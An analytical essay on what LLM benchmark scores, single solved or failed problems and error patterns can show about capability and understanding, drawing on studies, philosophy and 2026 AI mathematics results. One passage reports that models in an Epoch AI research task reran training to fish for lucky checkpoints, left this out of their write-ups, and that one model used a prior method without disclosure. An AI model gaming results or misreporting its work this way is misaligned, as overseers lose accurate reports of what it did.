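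### How much should a sweep change our minds?

However, abilities tend to be correlated in language models, so a system that wins by a wide margin on one kind of problem is probably better at others too. Results like those in the table of geometry, mechanics and circuits are possible but may be unusual.

Recent data support the reply. Zhu analyzed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single weighted sum of the twelve scores accounted for 79% of their variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor, but its data come from the same leaderboard operator,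 so this is hardly independent confirmation. Epoch AI found a weaker pattern in its own collection of benchmarks, where a single weighted sum accounted for about half of the variance.

Even when one common factor explains most of the variation in models' scores, two particular abilities may not be correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. Yet the correlation between the programming test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro was only 0.04, although that figure may rest on very few models.

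Much of the strength of these correlations also comes from comparing models released over several years, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. After Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. The correlations are therefore probably weaker among rivals released in the same month than the headline figures.

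It is also unclear why abilities are correlated. Epoch AI's essay describes two possible explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Anthropic's Claude models tended to be strong at tasks that require an agent to take many steps but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern the essay calls "Claudiness" and treats as slight evidence for the second explanation. If the second explanation is right, solving every problem of an unusual kind that only one developer has trained for is little evidence of other abilities.

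A simple model shows how much a lead on one kind of problem should shift our belief about which system is better in general. Assume that the gap between two systems on the tested kind of problem and the gap in their general capability follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and that we know nothing else about the systems. If A leads on the tested kind of problem by *d* standard deviations of the gaps between pairs of systems, the probability that A is better in general is Φ(*rd*/√(1 − *r*²)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

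| Correlation | A leads by one typical gap | A leads by two typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 66% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Which row of the table applies depends on the problem set. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its capability index, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but the index uses those same benchmarks as inputs, which raises the figures. Between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68. A few dozen problems by one author are narrower than most benchmarks, so a correlation of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for a varied set and two current rivals. If A solved every problem and its rival solved none, the probability that A is better in general would then rise from 50% to somewhere between 70% and 90%, provided the tester has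 read the answers and ruled out a default answer or a formatting fault as the cause. The original prime-number test belongs near the bottom of the table, because its scores mostly reflected which answer each model gave by default.

We usually have other evidence about the two systems, and it should count for more than the sweep. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from a plain average of their other eleven scores, which explained 77% of the variance. If B's published scores are higher across a dozen benchmarks, a 30 to 0 win for A on homemade problems is more likely due to a specialty of A's or a fault in the test than to general superiority.

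## Can a score on such a set show that a system understands the subject?

Davis and Aaronson doubted that even a perfect score for one system and a zero for the other would show that only the first "understands" the subject. Whether they were right depends partly on what "understands" means.

### Three meanings of "understands"

Someone who says that a system understands Davis's Lake Michigan problem, about how far apart Joe and Beth can live, could mean any of three things:

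| Meaning | What it requires here | What a score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system answers correctly for other lakes, distances and wordings | A good deal, if the problems sample those variations |
| Method | It takes the length of the lake into account instead of guessing from the numbers | Something, if other methods would give different answers |
| Inner state | It grasps the situation as a person does, perhaps consciously | Nothing, without a theory that links such states to answers |

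Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the disagreement with two cases. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school, because a cold is an infection and not just a set of symptoms. But nobody can fake fluency in Italian through an hour of perfect conversation, because fluency means speaking that way. People who equate understanding with reliability treat it like fluency, while those who think it requires a certain method or inner state treat it more like a cold, so for them a good performance could be misleading.

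### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument for caution is about intelligence, but it applies equally to understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People could type an enormous but finite number of different conversations in that time. Block's programmers list them all, keep those in which one side's replies are sensible, and store them in the machine. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It therefore has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster",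 because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are excellent, but we can't judge his own ability from them.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it as a counterexample to a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies.

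Shieber accepts this but points out that evidence doesn't have to be logical proof. If no physically possible machine could store enough answers, then any machine that passes must be producing them in some other way. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a lookup machine could keep up a conversation. He estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so each second multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or about 100,000. Even if the universe stored one bit in every cube a Planck length wide (about 10⁻³⁵ meters), it would hold only about 2⁶¹⁰ bits. The machine would run out of answers after 610/16.7 ≈ 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross such a large machine lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

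A machine that lasts an hour must therefore generate its answers from something much more compact than a table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson discusses some philosophers' argument that we could explain such a compact program only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. He finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to say whether such a program would be conscious. Shieber, too, claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that the Turing Test is sufficient for intelligence.

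### Does this reply work for a few dozen problems?

It is physically possible for a system to get a perfect score on 30 published problems by storing 30 answers. New problems are better evidence, but a lookup table for them may be physically possible too. Davis's twelve problems, for example, are about whether a route through three cities, such as Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, runs clockwise. A list of 1,000 cities contains about 166 million sets of three, so a table with one bit for the direction of each would take up about 21 megabytes. A better reason than physical limits to doubt that a model uses such a table is that hardly anyone would have had a reason to write one for it to memorize.

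A system that isn't using a lookup table could still be using many methods other than the right one. Suppose a shortcut gives the correct answer to 95% of the problems in a family. The shortcut has a 54% chance of solving 12 in a row, so a perfect score is less than twice as likely with a flawless method as with the shortcut. A single problem on which the shortcut must fail would distinguish the two methods much better.

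Current models can pick the right answer to some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. In Ovcharov's test, GPT-5.6 did this for about half of the Ukrainian law questions. A correct answer on that exam is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the law to the question.

### The clockwise cities

Sometimes a system's answer shows its method. When Davis gave the city problems to OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it looked up each city's longitude *x* and latitude *y* and treated them as coordinates on a flat map. It then applied the "shoelace" formula, which gives the area of a triangle with a plus or minus sign:

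area = ½[(*x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁) + (*x*₂*y*₃ − *x*₃*y*₂) + (*x*₃*y*₁ − *x*₁*y*₃)]

The result is negative if the route runs clockwise and positive if it runs counterclockwise.

Davis ran only three of the twelve problems. The model got all three right, and he gave it credit for the other nine because he expected the same method to work on them. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the score alone would not have justified that credit, but it was reasonable because Davis had seen the method.

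Because Davis knew the method, he also knew where it would fail. The flat map is cut along the 180° line of longitude, which runs through the Pacific, and he suggested a route that crosses it, from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back. The rounded coordinates are (−122, 38), (140, 36) and (116, −32), and the formula gives −8,932, which means clockwise. But on a map centered on the Pacific, San Francisco's longitude is 238 instead of −122, and the formula gives +3,308, which means counterclockwise, the correct answer on the globe.

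Davis didn't run this problem, because it wasn't in the original set, so we don't know whether o1-preview would have noticed the difficulty. He also suggested asking which way a traveler goes around the borders of France, and which way the pen moves when someone draws the loop of a 6, a question that looking up the coordinates of three cities doesn't help answer.

A skeptic could say that the model replaced the idea of clockwise with a formula that happens to work for most cities. A defender could reply that the formula is a correct account of clockwise on a flat surface, and that people who picture an ordinary world map would make the same mistake about the Pacific. Davis wondered whether o1-preview had found this "somewhat obscure procedure" in its training data or put it together from others, and thought it would probably be very hard to find out. Either way, if the model also answered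 his other suggested questions correctly, it would be harder to argue that it had only a formula for cities.

### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

We often credit a student with understanding a subject after they answer a few questions correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions will reveal the mistake.

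Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions about a concept a *keystone* if no person who misunderstands the concept could answer them all correctly. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and so could still answer them all correctly. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages. A human exam is a valid test of a model's understanding if models and people can misunderstand in the same ways.

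To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Share of wrong answers | Reported "potemkin rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% | 0.55 |
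| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40% | 0.40 |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% | 0.40 |

The researchers scaled the reported rate for the first task so that guessing would score 1, which makes the rate twice the share of wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme required one, and then recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

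The researchers also asked models to write examples and non-examples of the concepts, then asked the same models in a separate chat whether each one fit. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original labels about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini. In another test, each model wrote new questions related to benchmark questions it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time on average. For example, Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then failed to recognize that its answer was correct.

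These results are good evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use, at least in those models. The conclusion that the models don't understand the concepts is more doubtful. By the paper's formal definition, a single wrong answer shows that a model lacks the correct interpretation of a concept, but people who understand haiku sometimes miscount syllables. To address the worry that people might fail the tasks too, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. Human scores on the same tasks would be a stronger response. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation".

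Some of the answers counted as correct may also be debatable. For the psychology concepts, behavioral scientists judged whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. The models also rank very differently on the two self-checking tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had the highest rates of inconsistency about their own examples, but two of the three lowest rates in the grading test. The tests therefore probably don't measure a single quality that we could call understanding.

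Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether a longer exam would solve the problem. They required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it also got ten more examples right. The additional exam questions helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model that classifies 90% of examples correctly would meet it only 35% of the time.

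Exam scores are still useful under their argument. They acknowledge that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions of that kind. The score is evidence of reliability on exam questions, but inferring that the model can use the same concepts elsewhere requires a further assumption. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates don't describe current systems, but the assumption still needs to be checked for each new system.

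### Why a zero doesn't show a lack of understanding

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do in principle, from *performance*, what they do in a test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

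Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this could be because of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone describes a similar case in which nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy. He considered several obstacles that might have hidden the ability, such as differences in eyesight or in the available answers, and concluded that none explained the failure.

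The arithmetic in Davis's Arbitrary Numerical problems is an obstacle of this kind, because a wrong answer could come from a mistake in either the science or the calculation. His Calculation-Free problems remove the arithmetic but leave other obstacles. GPT-4's zero on the sorting problem involving the Hundred Years' War reflects how it used the plug-in more than what it knew about history.

Such obstacles can also distort a comparison between two systems. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 openly available models in four areas, each with a more demanding and a less demanding format. In one area, they asked the model which word was most likely to come next in a text, and separately measured the probability it gave to the right word. To answer the question, a model must interpret it as well as predict the word.

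The models generally did better with the less demanding format, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in every area but one of the four, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Suppose two models both know 80% of the grammar in a test, but its format lowers one model's score by 5 points and the other's by 25. Their scores will differ by 20 points even though they know the same amount of grammar. The models Hu and Frank tested had at most 70 billion parameters and weren't trained to follow instructions, so the effect may be much smaller in current systems.

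*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. They often ask whether a language model succeeded without having the ability being tested, but rarely whether it failed despite having it. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

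A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can take a variable number of internal steps before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ... were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few steps, but after more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". If the tester had allowed only a few steps, the model would have seemed unable to solve the problem.

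Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a successful method because it isn't the one humans use. They agree with Block that a system relying on a giant table of stored answers is not competent. But they argue that if a model has learned a general way to add, it can add, even if people do it differently. By this standard, o1-preview shouldn't be faulted merely for using a formula most people wouldn't use, but it can be faulted because the flat-map version fails for some routes.

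Millière and Rathkopf's account of task demands sets some limits on when defenders can explain away a system's failure. A demand must make performance worse, and it must be separate from the ability that the test is meant to measure. Arithmetic meets both conditions if the claim is about understanding physics concepts, but not if it is about solving numerical physics problems. Even when a demand does hide an ability, that ability is of little use to someone choosing a system unless the system can show it under the conditions of the job.

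### What would be better evidence?

A tester can change a problem and see whether the system's answer changes when it should. In the lake problem, replacing Joe's name should make no difference, but replacing Lake Michigan with a small pond should change the answer from yes to no. A system that merely associates this type of question with "yes" will get the pond version wrong.

In 2026 tests by Romanou and colleagues, even the most harmful paraphrase barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's benchmark scores. Its success on those benchmarks therefore depended little on the exact wording, which is some evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that Opus would cope with changes like the one from the lake to the pond. GPT-5's scores dropped more, but that doesn't show that it understood less, because it might have done better with more reasoning.

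Changing a problem can also make it harder in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then used a scrambled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. People have to keep count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go. Giving the models a counting tool would help to settle the dispute. If they then did as well as before, counting was the obstacle, and if not, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would look more plausible.

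Researchers can also examine the system's internal calculations for direct evidence of its method, which a tester can otherwise only infer from the answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. At one stage of training, a network had already developed a general method for adding, but memorized answers still interfered with it. This interference lowered the network's score on new problems, so the score understated what the network had learned.

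None of this would satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires a further inner state. According to Aaronson, the philosopher John Searle accepts that a program might pass every conceivable empirical test for intelligence but denies that this would be enough. On that view, 30 correct answers out of 30 cannot establish understanding, however new or varied the problems are.

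## What can one solved or failed problem establish?

One correct solution proves that a system can solve a problem, and one wrong answer proves that it doesn't always do so, but neither shows how often it succeeds. GPT-4 solved the charged-spheres exercise in one run out of ten, and a tester who saw only that run would not have known that it usually failed. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100% after one success in one attempt, and from 0% to 97.5% after one failure.

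One success proves that a system can solve a problem, and no number of failures can prove that it can't, because the next attempt might succeed. Davis and Aaronson tested two systems, both GPT-4 with a plug-in, and both were right about the 100-dimensional box, so such a system could handle at least some high-dimensional geometry. A single counterexample refutes the claim that a system always solves a kind of problem, and no number of successes can prove it. Both systems were wrong about how far apart Joe and Beth could live, so neither was always right about simple geography.

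A single success shows that a capability exists, but only in whatever produced that success. If a mathematician supplied the main idea, the success shows what the mathematician and the model can do together, but the model might have failed alone.

### How much should one result change our minds?

Suppose a system is either strong or weak, and we don't know which. A strong system would solve a hard problem with probability 0.2, and a weak one would solve it with probability 0.001. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the system is strong, divided by its probability if the system is weak. For a success, this is 0.2/0.001 = 200. For a failure, it is 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8.

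We update our belief by multiplying our starting odds by this ratio. If we thought "strong" and "weak" were equally likely, a success raises the probability of "strong" from 50% to 99.5%, while a failure lowers it only to 44%. It would take 24 failures to cancel out one success.

On a very easy problem, it is the failure that matters:

| Problem | Strong system solves it | Weak system solves it | A success favors "strong" by | A failure favors "weak" by |
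|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 20% | 0.1% | 200 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Very easy | 99.9% | 80% | 1.25 to 1 | 200 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio of 200 in the first row depends heavily on the 0.1%, which nobody could measure without thousands of attempts. It is also correct only if every apparent success is real. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system that doesn't solve the problem will appear to have solved it, perhaps because the solution was in its training data or the grader missed a mistake. The likelihood ratio for an apparent success falls from 200 to about 19.

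### Why nobody objects to a sample of one

Wang observes that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 problems, and one has fewer than 100. People may accept such small tests because no one can guess the answers to very hard problems. Wang points out that if a model solved an important open problem, we wouldn't object that the sample size was one. We would learn a lot from that success because we had thought it almost impossible.

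For the same reason, though, the tester should expect the system to fail, and a failure tells us very little. In the example of the very hard problem, if there is a 50% chance that the system is strong, the chance that it succeeds is only about 10%. The tester could choose problems that systems solve more often, but a single success would no longer be remarkable. Wang concludes that either such a test gives no information or its problems are not that special.

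Once systems start to succeed, ordinary statistical standards apply again, even if guessing is impossible. Wang's argument uses a mixed system that draws on the answers of two models. Suppose it picks a model at random for each problem, and on 20 of the problems exactly one of the two is right. The mixed system will get about 10 of those 20, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Two mixed systems built this way are equally good by construction, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 problems. One could easily lead the other by three problems through chance alone, however hard the problems were.

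An open problem is also different because people care about that particular problem. Wang notes that problem-sampling noise doesn't matter if the goal is to settle a specific question such as P versus NP. A correct proof settles it permanently, even if the system would fail on the next thousand attempts. Most work isn't like this. The lecture notes *Predictable Noise in LLM Benchmarks* point out that many everyday tasks for agents are more important economically, though less intellectual. A company that gives an agent such tasks every day needs to know how often it succeeds.

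Wang also suggests learning more from each problem. Interviewers can learn a lot from a few hard questions because they see how the candidate solved them and whether the answer seems memorized. A typical test of a language model records only "right" or "wrong", even when the model has worked on the problem for hours.

### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a logical formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying all 2ⁿ combinations of values takes exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Because the hypothesis covered every algorithm, one that always takes less than exponential time was enough to refute it.

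On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the hypothesis, as AFP reported in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

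These results prove that both companies had a system that could refute the hypothesis. They don't show which system is better, because both systems solved the problem. Anthropic's figure of 14 million tokens doesn't show which is better either. To compare efficiency, we would need the same figure from OpenAI, and both figures would have to include failed attempts.

If only one company had announced a refutation, that would still have been weak evidence that its system was better. The other company might have tried and failed, but it might also have been working on something else.

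Exactly what a system achieved also matters. OpenAI's model settled a major theoretical question, but its algorithm doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT problems in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm saves no time on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, because it tries every combination, and no computer could store a larger input.

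### One training method, two partial scores

Some tests give partial credit for progress on a single hard task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better method for training language models. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips used for AI training. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on SDPO.

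OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye say Fable's method failed to improve performance. These percentages measure the size of each system's improvement relative to SDPO's, not the share of such tasks on which the system would match human researchers.

The scores show that neither model matched SDPO in this test. They are only weak evidence that Sol is better at inventing training methods, even though Sol's 15% is more than seven times the other model's 2%. They come from one task and don't show how much either model's result would vary if it started again. Sol's score also depends on how it is calculated. A generous assessment gives 35%, while the 15% accounts for Sol's method making training much slower and counts only improvements within the scope of the task. Even those improvements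 seem to have come from existing methods that Sol copied, so they may not reflect any ability to invent.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better results by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). The best of ten runs that differ only by chance is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can appear to work. Owen and Bye excluded these gains, but the models' write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out.

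On another training task, Fable 5 did better than Sol. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best results of 18 models in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 35.9% for Sol. Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days and Sol for 6.1, but the extra time doesn't explain the lead, because after 24 hours Fable 5 had already closed about 41% of the gap and Sol about 19%.

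The two models used different harnesses, which can also affect the results. Another model, Kimi K3, closed 52.2% of the gap with one harness and 45.8% with another, but that difference is small next to Fable 5's lead. Sol did better on one task and Fable 5 on the other, so the two tasks together don't show which model is better at this kind of research.

A higher score on Epoch AI's task would not necessarily have proved that a model can invent such a method. The newer GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it based its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so. Its result is therefore evidence about how well it can carry out a known idea.

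### Ten research problems

First Proof's questions were designed to prevent this kind of recall. Abouzaid and colleagues published the answers to the first batch only in encrypted form. They also asked people who tried the questions with AI to share full transcripts, which can reveal whether a person supplied an idea. Kolda writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the aim was to assess what AI systems can solve autonomously.

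OpenAI thought that at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. It also said that it had asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented on them, and that it had chosen the best of a few attempts on some problems. Google DeepMind reported that its agent Aletheia had solved six problems without human help, in the opinion of most of the experts who checked them. Each correct proof shows that the process behind it can succeed. But these first totals of five and six don't show which system is more capable, because the companies gave their systems different amounts of help and selected the answers differently.

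The second batch was more controlled. An anonymous jury graded four systems on the same ten problems, and Nature reported that the best system scored six. Scientific American said it got six or seven "basically right", so the score depends on how strict the grader is. Even if the problems were a random sample of research mathematics, the 95% Wilson interval for six out of ten would run from 31% to 83%.

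The four systems together solved only seven of the ten problems, so if the best one solved six, no rival can have beaten it on more than one. Even so, ten problems are too few to establish that it is superior. By the exact McNemar test, its lead over a rival would be statistically significant only if the rival had solved nothing. A rival that solved one problem would lose by five to zero if the best system also solved that problem, or by six to one if it did not, and neither split is significant.

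The systems also differed in cost, because three of the four were harnesses, which improve results at substantial expense. A user willing to pay that much can accept the scores as they are, but the scores don't show how the systems would perform on the same budget.

### How many attempts did it take?

A published success often comes without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose someone tries a system on many problems like the very hard one, which a strong system solves 20% of the time and a weak one 0.1%, and reports only whether it solved any. If the attempts are independent, the evidence quickly disappears:

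| Attempts | Chance that a strong system has a success to report | Chance that a weak one does | How much the report favors "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 200 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 to 1 |

The report still proves that the system can solve such a problem, but without the number of attempts, it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

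Thomas Bloom says in The Decoder that big AI companies are attacking many open problems at once "and only reporting the successes, of course". He was commenting on a 50-year-old mathematical problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved in under an hour. *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (Hunt, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results together when it announced its refutation of the hypothesis. That number is impressive, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems OpenAI's models tried and failed to solve.

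A single announced success can also involve a huge number of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Whether they can was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed the model at the remaining problems on the list, and that solving this one took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. If the agents had worked independently, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a proof, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. They may well have worked together, in which case the success belongs to the whole group. Either way, the result doesn't show what one agent could do on an ordinary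 budget.

Unreported failures also make it harder to judge how difficult the solved problems were. Bloom thinks the problems AI has solved in this way required only existing theory and a lot of patience, and are probably a small proportion of open problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. An easy solution can therefore go unnoticed for decades.

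This weakens the evidence from a single success, because the problem may have been easier than anyone thought. Suppose there is a 10% chance that our very hard problem is easier than it looks, and that in that case a strong system would solve it 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. A success on the first attempt would then favor the system being strong by only about 9 to 1, instead of 200 to 1.

If one of two equally capable systems gets more attempts at a problem, it can look more capable. Suppose A and B each have a 1% chance of solving a famous problem on any attempt. A's developer makes 300 attempts and B's makes ten. There is an 86% chance that A solves the problem and B doesn't.

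## Which patterns in the errors are worth believing?

One of Davis's problems asks for the angle between Sirius and the sun as seen from Vega. The correct answer is 5.6 degrees, but GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha answered 0.005 degrees. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter replied that the angle depends on the time of year and even the time of day, because the earth and Vega "both orbit the Sun". Both answers scored zero, but the second contains a false claim about astronomy that a tester could look for in other answers.

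Davis and Aaronson read all 210 answers from the two systems. They acknowledge that this gives no statistical measure of confidence, but it let them describe in detail what went wrong. The risk is that anyone who reads that many answers closely will find patterns, even if the errors are random.

### What the answers showed

Both systems did best on problems that a single formula can solve. They often did poorly on problems that a person would solve by picturing the scene, such as the eclipse problems, and on problems that combine several kinds of calculation. They also had trouble with very large and very small numbers. Davis and Aaronson compared the systems' overall performance to a middling undergraduate's, though they tested no students, and noted that the comparison didn't hold in detail. The systems solved a linear algebra problem that strong students would find hard, but failed eclipse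 problems that average high-school students should find easy.

Many failures happened at the interface between GPT-4 and the plug-in. The 40 unsuccessful calls for the date of the Hundred Years' War are the most extreme case. On another problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in its numerator and denominator, and GPT-4 neither estimated its value nor asked for a decimal. Some calls were pointless, such as when GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha the formula F = ma, asked for F, and got back "a m".

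The interface pattern is the easiest to believe because the calls are on record, so nobody has to guess at a hidden cause. SciBench also reported it that summer on an independent set of problems, where GPT-4's programs in Wolfram's language often had syntax errors.

The spatial pattern is harder to test. On the Arbitrary Numerical problems, both systems did better on three-dimensional geometry than on the other problems. Code Interpreter solved five of the 11 geometry problems (45%) and five of the other 21 (24%). But the five geometry problems it solved need little more than standard formulas, such as the volume of a prism or the period of an orbit. The six it failed require placing several points in space, such as the corners of a rotated cube, or Houston and a satellite. The three geometry problems Wolfram Alpha solved were also formula problems.

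If five successes fell at random among 11 problems, the chance that they would match a given group of five is 1 in 462. A match would be impressive if someone had grouped the problems before the test, but anyone who groups them now has seen the scores and can choose a description that fits.

The error labels also give only weak evidence that one system understood the questions better than the other. Davis and Aaronson marked some answers to the Arbitrary Numerical problems "misunderstood problem", meaning that if a human had given the answer, a grader would say they hadn't understood the question. They call applying such labels to AI "reckless anthropomorphism" and intend them only as suggestions. Wolfram Alpha's answers got this label eight times and Code Interpreter's four times. A real difference in understanding would be odd, since GPT-4 read the questions in both systems. Both systems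 got the label on four of the problems, so the difference comes from four others, where only Wolfram Alpha got it. That 4 to 0 split has an exact p-value of 0.125.

### When does an explanation reflect how the answer was reached?

Much of this analysis relies on the systems' explanations of their own solutions, but a language model can produce a likely answer and a likely explanation that have little to do with each other. Davis and Aaronson gave two reasons for trusting the explanations of numerical answers. First, when GPT-4 sends a query to the plug-in and uses the result, the answer clearly depends on the query. Second, apart from a few answers that anyone can look up, the right number can only come from a correct calculation.

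Neither reason applies to most yes-or-no and multiple-choice problems. A guess can be right, and even when GPT-4 called a plug-in, the plug-in didn't produce the final answer. On the score sheet, 37 correct answers to Calculation-Free problems outside the sorting family came with an explanation, and Davis and Aaronson judged seven of these explanations wrong or nonsensical. For instance, both systems correctly said that Joe could live 1,000 miles from Walden Pond and 10 miles from Beth, who lives 1,000 miles from Lake Michigan, but gave wrong reasons.

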